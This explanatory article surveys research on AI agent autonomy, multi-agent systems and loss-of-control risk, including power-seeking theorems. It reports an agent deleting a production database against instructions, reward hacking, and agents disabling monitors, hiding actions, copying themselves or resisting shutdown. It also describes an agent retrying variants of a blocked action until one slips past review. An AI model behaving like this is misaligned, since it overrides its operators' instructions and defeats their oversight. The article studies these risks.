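# AI agents, autonomy and communication: why they raise concern about loss of control, and how researchers assess the risk

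## What autonomy, agent communication and loss of control mean

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code shell or an email account. Businesses use agents for software engineering, research and customer service. In what is known as delegation, a person gives the agent a goal and the permissions to pursue it instead of instructing each step. Some researchers worry that agents with enough freedom, or enough contact with one another, could start acting in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. Others consider the severe versions of this outcome implausible. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "autonomy" and "loss of control" each cover a wide range of situations, so a claim about one end of the range is easy to mistake for a claim about the other.

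### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, the model only returns an answer. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that connects it to tools and a memory and runs it repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this software "scaffolding".

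*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the running example of a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model reads this request together with a description of the tools it may use, then chooses an action, such as a web search. The browser carries out the search, and the scaffolding adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses again, and might open an article, download a dataset, or write a script to chart the data. This loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the loop to two lines of code that execute the next step for as long as the work should continue. The model determines which of the functions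 provided by people run, when, and with what inputs.

An agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. For example, an agent might misread a statistic, put it in a chart, and then base a conclusion on the chart. Its actions also take effect while it is still working on the task. A chatbot's answer has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it, but an agent with an email account can send a message before anyone has checked it.

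### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent may decide and do without a person's approval, and for how long. It has several dimensions, which a developer can adjust separately.

Permissions set what the agent may do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish them from "affordances", the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that an agent's surroundings offer. For example, an agent connected to a mail account, which is an affordance, might have permission to draft emails but not to send them. Approval requirements determine whether the agent must stop and ask before every action, only before certain listed actions, or not at all.

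Length of run is how long the loop runs before a person checks on it. Longer runs have become practical as agents have improved. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the length of task agents could handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Finally, agents differ in how free they are to set subgoals. The user who asks about the economy has not specified which datasets to trust, or what to do when a useful article is behind a paywall. A more autonomous agent settles more of these points itself.

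Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by how little its user is involved, and treat the range of actions it can take as a separate property, "agency". An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. They contrast an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. By their definition, the calculator agent is more autonomous. Assessing risk requires considering both properties, since an unsupervised agent that can only use a calculator can do very little damage.

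Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. Feng and colleagues propose a five-level scale for AI agents, with each level defined by the role that remains for the user. In their example, the levels differ most clearly when the agent gets stuck.

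| Level | User's role | Who plans the report on the economy | What happens at a paywall or login screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises pages on request | The user is doing the browsing and deals with it |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | The agent reports the problem and the user decides |
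| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and direction | The agent asks for the credentials it lacks |
| 4 | Approver | The agent plans alone and shows the plan only for information | The agent asks for credentials, and skips articles it still cannot open |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans alone and revises the plan as it goes | The agent keeps trying solutions or finds a way round |

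At Level 5 the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, while a mediocre one can run alone on a simple job. However, their proposed test mixes capability with design. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement in stages until the agent passes, and assigns the level at which it passed. An agent therefore gets a lower level whether it fails alone because it lacks the ability or because it stops to ask the user.

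The levels also don't rank agents by danger. Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn money on its own, while a Level 4 agent needs a user's approval to do so. Feng and colleagues argue that the two pose similar risks if approval takes only a single click. They also warn of rubber-stamping, where a user who has stopped paying attention approves whatever the agent requests. Such an agent is designed for Level 4 but in practice has close to Level 5 freedom.

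Mitchell and colleagues instead base their scale on how much the model controls what the program does. It runs from systems where the model's output has no influence on the program's next step to "fully autonomous" ones, where the model creates and executes new code. A coding agent that writes and runs its own scripts would count as fully autonomous on this scale even if a person had to approve each run, a requirement that would place it no higher than Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, says that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, but whether that is right depends a good deal on the scale used.

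### How agents communicate

Agents form a multi-agent system when their actions or messages affect one another, even if nobody designed them to cooperate. Agents in such a system can communicate in quite different ways.

Developers design some communication between agents by setting up a lead agent, or orchestrator, which splits a job into parts and hands them to subagents. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a literature review in which each subagent researches one aspect of the question in parallel. This saves time, but an error by one subagent can pass into the combined result. This arrangement also complicates the autonomy scale, because Feng and colleagues count any person or AI system that makes the initial request as a "user". In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot calls on a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot that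 agent's user. A subagent could therefore be at Level 2, in constant collaboration with its user, and have no contact with a human.

Open communication takes place between agents that have different owners and often run on models from different companies. For example, a customer's shopping agent might haggle with a retailer's sales agent. Google's Agent2Agent protocol is one attempt to standardise how agents exchange messages. These exchanges are difficult to test because no single developer controls both agents. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva observe that most safety evaluations happen inside individual laboratories. They found no framework that requires or enables laboratories to check how their agents behave together.

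Agents can also affect one another through any system they share, without sending each other messages. For example, one agent may edit a file in a code repository that another agent later reads, and the edit can influence the second agent's next action. Nobody has to plan this channel, so it may go unmonitored. High-frequency trading programs, which were much simpler than today's agents, affected one another in this way during the "flash crash" of 2010. Each program reacted to prices that the others' orders had moved, and these escalating reactions contributed to a 15-minute collapse of the US stock market. SIPRI puts the cost at about $1 trillion.

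Agents may fail together without any contact. If they run on the same model or rely on the same tool, one weakness can affect all of them at once. Researchers call this correlated failure. So if ten agents make the same mistake on the same day, that alone is not evidence that they communicated.

### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues define the term in nearly these words, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

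In active loss of control, AI systems undermine people's controls, for instance by disabling a monitor, hiding what they have done, or copying themselves to computers their operators cannot reach. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. A government office might let agents process its benefit claims for so many years that no member of staff knows how to do the work. Switching the agents off would then leave claimants unpaid, even though no agent had resisted human control. Casper and Mindermann add a case that fits neither description neatly, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous agents and leave them to run on their own.

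Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: the AI system has the capability to undermine control, it has a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and its deployment gives it the opportunity. Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is how often it tends to do it. One success is enough to demonstrate a capability, but estimating propensity takes many trials under conditions that resemble real use.

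Harmful propensities can come from misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching that location equally, and the agent had learned to reach the location.

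Reward hacking is a related problem in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. If a developer scored reports on the economy by their number of references, an agent could score well by citing irrelevant papers. Even without misalignment, a person could instruct a system to undermine control, and Stix and colleagues think an ordinary malfunction in a system with enough access could set off a disaster.

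Oversight is the means by which people observe, approve, correct or stop an AI system. People may be able to do some of these things but not others. For example, the Level 5 user in the table can observe everything the system does through the logs and stop it with the switch, but cannot correct individual steps.

### From a deleted database to permanent disempowerment

Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues judge that the event arguably counts, because the company had failed to direct the agent reliably. It does not count under the definition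 Bengio and colleagues use, because regaining control was simple.

Stix and colleagues propose sorting loss of control into three grades by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, including stopping the AI system and anything it has set in motion. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

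They then extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works to place on the scale. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction. All 12 lie above the $1.4 billion line, while the deleted database, a failure that actually happened, lies far below it.

The grades are more useful than the graph. Stix and colleagues had no better measure, so they used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. As a result, the graph cannot show an event that is severe but short, such as the 15-minute flash crash, or one that is mild but impossible to end. They also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose the power to decide their own future, because they considered its nature too uncertain. This omits the most serious result of passive loss of control.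 Persistence also differs from irreversibility, because harm that has been stopped may still be impossible to undo. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. For example, an operator might halt an agent within seconds but be unable to restore a database it deleted because there is no backup.

All this limits what a probability alone can convey. If two researchers put the chance of "loss of control" by 2035 at 90% and 2%, they may agree about what will happen but define the term differently. If the first counts any episode in which people fail to direct a system reliably, 90% is too low, because such episodes have already occurred. If the second means extinction, 2% is alarming. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a probability alone omits severity. It also leaves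 open whether people could recover and what recovery would take. A week without a payment system and a permanent loss of political power call for very different precautions, even if they are equally likely. Bengio and colleagues restrict their main discussion of loss of control to the active form, whereas Casper and Mindermann include the passive form, so an estimate under one definition cannot simply replace an estimate under the other.

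## Why useful agents are given autonomy and made to work together

Companies give agents autonomy mainly to save people's time. A long task involves many small decisions, and the fewer of them a person has to approve, the more time the agent saves. Teams of agents can also save time, because many large tasks divide into parts that several agents can work on at once. The agents must then pass on their results to be combined. These reasons apply to many tasks, but an agent may not need all the freedom a developer could give it.

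### What approvals cost

Developers can't make most of an agent's decisions in advance. An agent studying AI's effect on the economy, for example, doesn't know which datasets exist until it searches for them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) gives this as the reason a research agent has to work for many turns on its own.

People could still approve each step, but this would take many reviewers. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each takes 60 consequential actions an hour, such as sending an email or changing a file. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action can check 120 an hour, so reviewing all 6,000 would take 50 people, or one for every two agents.

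This assumes that the agents keep working while they wait for approval. If each agent stops instead, every action takes 90 seconds rather than 60, even when a reviewer is always free. The company then needs only 34 reviewers, but the work takes 50% longer. Faster agents make the problem worse because people do not read any faster. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) points out that a user who must approve every command cannot start a large task and walk away.

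The reviewers may not catch much either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Nearly all of those requests may be harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic's engineers describe in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful in their real jobs.

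Anthropic also reports that business customers who let an automated check replace most approvals submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. This is weaker evidence because Anthropic sells the product, and the developers who chose the new setting may already have been more productive.

### Dividing the work among agents

Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that plans the work and saves the plan to a memory, in case the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. It then creates subagents, typically three to five, each with an objective and a description of what to return. The subagents search at the same time and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether another round is needed, and a separate agent adds citations at the end.

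On Anthropic's internal research tests, a team led by the model Claude Opus 4, with copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one query at a time and failed. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

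The team used far more computing power, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat. Early versions also had coordination problems. Some lead agents created 50 subagents for a simple question. When a lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" without dividing up the topic, two subagents did the same work on current supply chains while a third researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis.

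The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both teamwork and greater token use. Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The agents also communicated very little. Subagents reported to the lead agent but could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not redirect them until they had finished.

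OpenAI relied on communication much more heavily in September 2026, when it set agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. About 88 hours after the first agents started, it proved that a breakdown can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

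Nobody could have approved this work step by step. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or about 31,000 an hour. At 30 seconds per message, about 256 people would have had to be reading at all times to keep up. They would still have missed most of the work, because the agents produced about 48,000 tokens of output for every message they sent.

People directed the effort at a higher level. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, the researchers moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. When the agents had finished, another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into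 Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Few business tasks produce results that are this easy to verify.

The proof shows what a large team can achieve, but how much the messages contributed is unclear because OpenAI did not report a comparison in which the same number of agents worked alone with the same computing power. OpenAI also switched to an improved version of the model partway through.

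### When a single agent does as well

A fair test gives a single agent as much computing power as the team, but many published comparisons don't. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a model that answered only once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could produce several answers and combine them, for instance by majority vote. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%, while a simple vote among five answers, with no discussion, reached 74.7%.

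Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an explanation from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out a detail that the next agent needs, but it cannot contain more evidence about the answer than the material it came from. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, giving single agents and teams the same budget of tokens for reasoning. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

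Under the inequality, a team can still do better than a single agent in two situations. First, models often overlook details in long texts, so a team that divides a long text may get more out of it than one agent reading all of it. Second, if the agents start with different evidence, no single agent has all of C. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages add no information when all agents start with the same evidence, so communication can help most when their evidence differs. Yet in an experiment that gave each agent a different part of the evidence, debating agents scored below both a control group whose messages had mismatched content and random guessing among the four possible answers.

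*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four team designs on six sets of tasks to find which practical tasks suit teams. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and a matched total number of steps. The table gives each team's change in performance relative to the single agent.

| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
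|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software engineering | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another follows the news, but planning in Minecraft doesn't. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was needed. Depending on their design, teams had a coordination overhead of 58% to 515% relative to the single agent.

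Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough because their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in results. The models they tested are also now more than a year old. Better models will exceed 45% on more of these tasks, which will reduce the need for teams, although companies can respond by attempting larger projects.

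Adding agents eventually stops helping, even on suitable tasks. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises with the number of agents, peaks and then falls, while token use grows with the square of that number. This quadratic growth occurs whenever every agent reads every other agent's messages. If each agent writes once to every other agent, ten agents exchange 90 messages and a hundred exchange 9,900.

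### Competitive pressure to delegate

How much a company delegates to AI agents depends partly on its competitors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that competition between companies and between countries selects for AI systems that are more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. The approval calculation shows how this could happen. A company that pays 50 people to review its agents has higher costs than a rival that pays none, so the rival can offer lower prices. If failures are rare, or mostly harm outsiders, the rival's customers may notice only the lower prices.

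Competition can also discourage recklessness, since a company whose agents delete customers' data will lose business. Mitchell and colleagues observed in 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. The pressure to remove approvals is therefore likely to be strongest where failures are rare, hard to trace or harmful mainly to other people.

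### Whether usefulness requires autonomy

Commercial pressure explains why companies delegate, but it does not show that useful AI requires autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They examined how handing over control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They accept that autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but conclude that the risks grow too, partly because actions that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. Security also becomes harder. If developers write all the code an agent can run, they can block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes new code may open routes to them that developers did not foresee.

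Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, which leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews went to their stations before people cross-checked other warning systems and found the error.

People may choose the more autonomous agents anyway, but that wouldn't show the choice is wise. A better objection to the argument against full autonomy is that coding agents exist to write and run code, so the benefit is clear. The strength of this objection depends on what "fully autonomous" means. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, any agent that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, but elsewhere they restrict the term to agents that do so "beyond predefined constraints". OpenAI says it kept its Navier–Stokes agents isolated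 and monitored, so they would be fully autonomous by the first definition and probably not by the second. The argument is stronger under the second definition, because it is then an argument against removing the limits, not against long runs within them. The 1980 case supports this narrower position. A human check was valuable there because a retaliatory strike would have been irreversible.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that is not an agent at all, which they call "Scientist AI". One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It weights each theory by the standard Bayesian rule:

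P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory).

The first term on the right is high if the theory fits the data, and the second is high if the theory is simple. The system then takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. If two theories have equal weight and only one of them predicts that a drug is harmful, the system reports a real chance of harm instead of picking one theory and presenting its prediction as certain.

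Bengio and colleagues think an AI system can pose most loss-of-control risks only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but outputs only probabilities. Its training objective has one correct answer to each question, which is meant to keep it from choosing answers for their effects. Scientists could use it to develop hypotheses and design experiments. It could also replace the human reviewers by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. To do this, it would have to be at least as capable as the agents it checks.

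Critics reply that turning such a system into an agent would be easy, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A user could build an ordinary agent loop around the system by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, having other software carry out the answer, and reporting back what happened. Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI screen the questions and answers for danger, backed by regulation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later formal argument for the design, addresses goals that might arise inside the predictor, and states that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent.

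Many users will also want an agent to do the work for them. Someone with a broken database wants it repaired, and a system that only estimates whether a repair would work leaves a person to do the job. Bengio largely accepts this. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the world is demanding agents and that he now plans an agentic version. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose its actions accordingly. He believes the same kind of mathematical guarantee can cover this agent. The plan is far from a practical test against leading models, since training at that scale would cost billions of dollars and LawZero, his organisation, had raised about $35 million. Non-agentic AI remains a serious option for tasks that only require an answer, but Bengio, its best-known advocate,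 no longer proposes it as a general replacement for agents.

### How much autonomy the argument establishes

For tasks with many dependent steps, agents need to work for long stretches without a person approving each action. The case for this autonomy is strongest when people can check the result and undo mistakes before they cause harm. A mathematical proof meets both conditions. Payments to suppliers are easy to check afterwards but can be hard to recover.

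People can still approve rare, irreversible actions when agents otherwise act on their own. If 2% of the 6,000 hourly actions in the example are of this kind, there are 120 requests an hour, which one person can review at 30 seconds each or four people at two minutes each. But a person or a program must first identify these actions, and any dangerous action it misses will go ahead without review. People can also approve plans instead of individual steps. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its coding agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but the difference suggests that they read the plans.

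To be useful, agents need less freedom to communicate than to act. Sharing results helps when each agent has seen something the others have not, and reporting to a lead agent is often enough. Agents need contact with other people's agents only when the task involves other parties, such as when a shopping agent negotiates with a retailer's agent. They can do both through channels that people can monitor.

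## The theoretical case that autonomy raises the risk

Autonomy could make loss of control more likely in four ways. People get fewer chances to step in, small error rates add up over long runs, broad permissions make each error more damaging, and an agent with a goal may have reason to hold on to resources, access or its ability to keep running. The first three can cause harm through ordinary mistakes, without any agent working against people. Arguments that AI systems might deliberately escape control depend mainly on the fourth, which critics dispute most. Some also argue that people could lose control gradually even if no agent seeks power.

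### Fewer chances to intervene

An error is easiest to fix before its effects become permanent. Suppose an agent starts deleting files it should have kept, and 10 actions later it overwrites the last backup. A person who inspects the work after every 5 actions will always do so before the backup is lost, but someone who inspects it after every 100 actions has only a 10% chance of doing so, if the error is equally likely to start at any point. A faster agent also leaves less time to press the off-switch. Those 10 actions take 10 minutes at one action a minute, but only 10 seconds at one action a second.

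Removing a check reduces safety little, however, if the check rarely caught errors. In Anthropic's study of approvals, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two independent checks of that quality would stop the deletion about 25% of the time, and one careful check just before the agent overwrites the backup could stop it much more often. The safety a company loses by dropping approvals therefore depends on how long errors stay reversible and how often its reviewers catch them, both of which it can measure.

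### How small error rates add up

If an agent has a chance p of making a serious error on each action, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one serious error in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses an error rate of 0.1% per action. The last column shows the results if a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, lowering the rate to 0.01%.

| Actions in the run | Chance of a serious error, no review | Chance of a serious error that review misses |
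|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Review of this quality lets the agent work ten times as long at the same risk. It does not make long runs safe indefinitely.

Independence means that each action has the same chance of error whatever happened before, but real errors often share a cause. If an agent misreads its instructions, it may get many actions wrong in that run while other runs go well. Suppose 10% of runs have an error rate of 1% per action and the rest have no errors. The average error rate is still 0.1% per action, but only about 10% of 1,000-action runs now contain a serious error, compared with 63% if errors were independent. Failed runs are therefore rarer but worse, with ten errors each on average.

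Errors can also cause further errors, which makes the later part of a run riskier than the formula implies, while an agent that repairs its own mistakes makes it less risky. Reviews are not always independent either, because an agent may respond to a blocked action by trying variations. If each variation has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one gets through reaches 52% after seven attempts.

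The 0.1% is only an illustration. Actual error rates have to be measured, and they differ between tasks and fall as models improve. But people tend to give better models longer tasks, and halving the error rate while doubling the length of the run leaves the result almost unchanged.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to treating such errors as a step towards an AI takeover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control, as they have done with earlier technologies. A simple calculation supports this objection. To take control from people, an agent would need to perform many actions that serve the same end. If each such action occurred only as a random error, with a probability of 0.1%, the chance of five in a row would be one in a thousand trillion. Accumulated errors can therefore explain a deleted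 database, or even a disaster if the agent has enough access, but not a sustained effort to evade control, which would need something that pushes many actions in the same direction.

### Broad permissions and the "normal technology" view

The same mistake does more harm when an agent has access to more. If an agent runs the wrong deletion command on a test copy of a database, the company might lose $1,000 of staff time. If the agent runs it on the live database and also has access to the backups, the company might lose $1 million. Confining the agent to the copy would cut the expected loss a thousandfold, while review that catches nine errors in ten would cut it only tenfold. In their proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues list limiting an agent's scope of action among the ways to make it safer, along with limiting its knowledge and planning horizon.

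Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations can rely on limits like these. Security engineers already try to give each program only the access its job requires, and they can do the same with AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect deployment to be slow, because organisations have to change how they work before a new technology is much use. An AI system would have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at that stage.

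Their position resembles the "replacement doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). This doctrine covers a broad range of views in which AI takes over some or most human tasks without causing human extinction or giving one country military dominance over all others.

The prediction of slow deployment looks weaker for software than for most other work. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, already uses an automated check by default in place of most human approvals. Hospitals and banks may take much longer. But slow average adoption gives little protection if the danger comes from the fastest adopters, such as AI companies running their newest models internally.

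Limits on permissions work where companies apply them, but they also restrict what the agent can do. A coding agent needs permission to run new code, which is one of the broadest permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that narrow permissions are possible, but only evidence from real deployments can show whether companies will keep them narrow when rivals do not.

### Why an agent might resist being stopped

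Goals could give an AI system's behavior a common direction, which random errors lack. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", to protect themselves and acquire resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) illustrated this with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot cannot play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

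The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to its final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are staying in operation, keeping one's current final goals, improving one's reasoning and technology, and acquiring resources.

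Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If he is right, greater intelligence alone would not make an agent care about people.

A modest goal does not necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom describes an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32, because each check would slightly raise its confidence that it had succeeded. It would continue as long as it could use more resources without giving up anything it cared about.

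Bostrom adds other conditions. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily obtain and use them, or for one with equally powerful competitors. Self-preservation is useful only if the agent's goal extends into the future, and a software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

These conditions explain why autonomy matters to the argument. An agent that answers a question in two minutes and then stops gains almost nothing from acquiring extra servers. An agent that has to run a business for a year could gain a lot from extra money and access, and would have little chance of succeeding if someone shut it down in the first week. Long runs and broad permissions therefore give an agent stronger instrumental reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, if it plans towards a goal at all. Whether trained models do this, and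 how consistently, is an empirical question.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and each action sets the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives every state a score. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that earn the most reward possible.

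They define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can obtain from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over reward functions, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can choose the better of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3.

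The main results come from counting how many possible goals favour each action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simple example based on the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits has it in the other four. Most assignments therefore favour staying alive, because survival leads to more outcomes.

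Turner and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in any finite environment with certain symmetries. Roughly, if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually appears in these models as a single state with no exit. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal under most reward functions.

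The theorems describe optimal policies, so they do not show that a trained model will behave this way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments. "Most reward functions" also means most possible ones, while developers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues say they do not formally understand when power-seeking in their sense would take power from others, and their claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

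Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality. They require only that a decision-making process be "retargetable", which means that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has at least n distinct variants that lead to the larger one, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. Their result covers many more kinds of agent than optimal ones. But "power-seeking" implies little here, because even a program that has no goal and picks outcomes at random qualifies. In the Pac-Man example, such a program would survive two times out of three.

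The extension does suggest why more capable agents could be more worrying. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its reward could not direct it to anything outside. Algorithms that explore better can reach more outcomes, and a developer can more easily redirect them by changing the reward. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that an agent may appear safe only because it is not yet able to behave otherwise.

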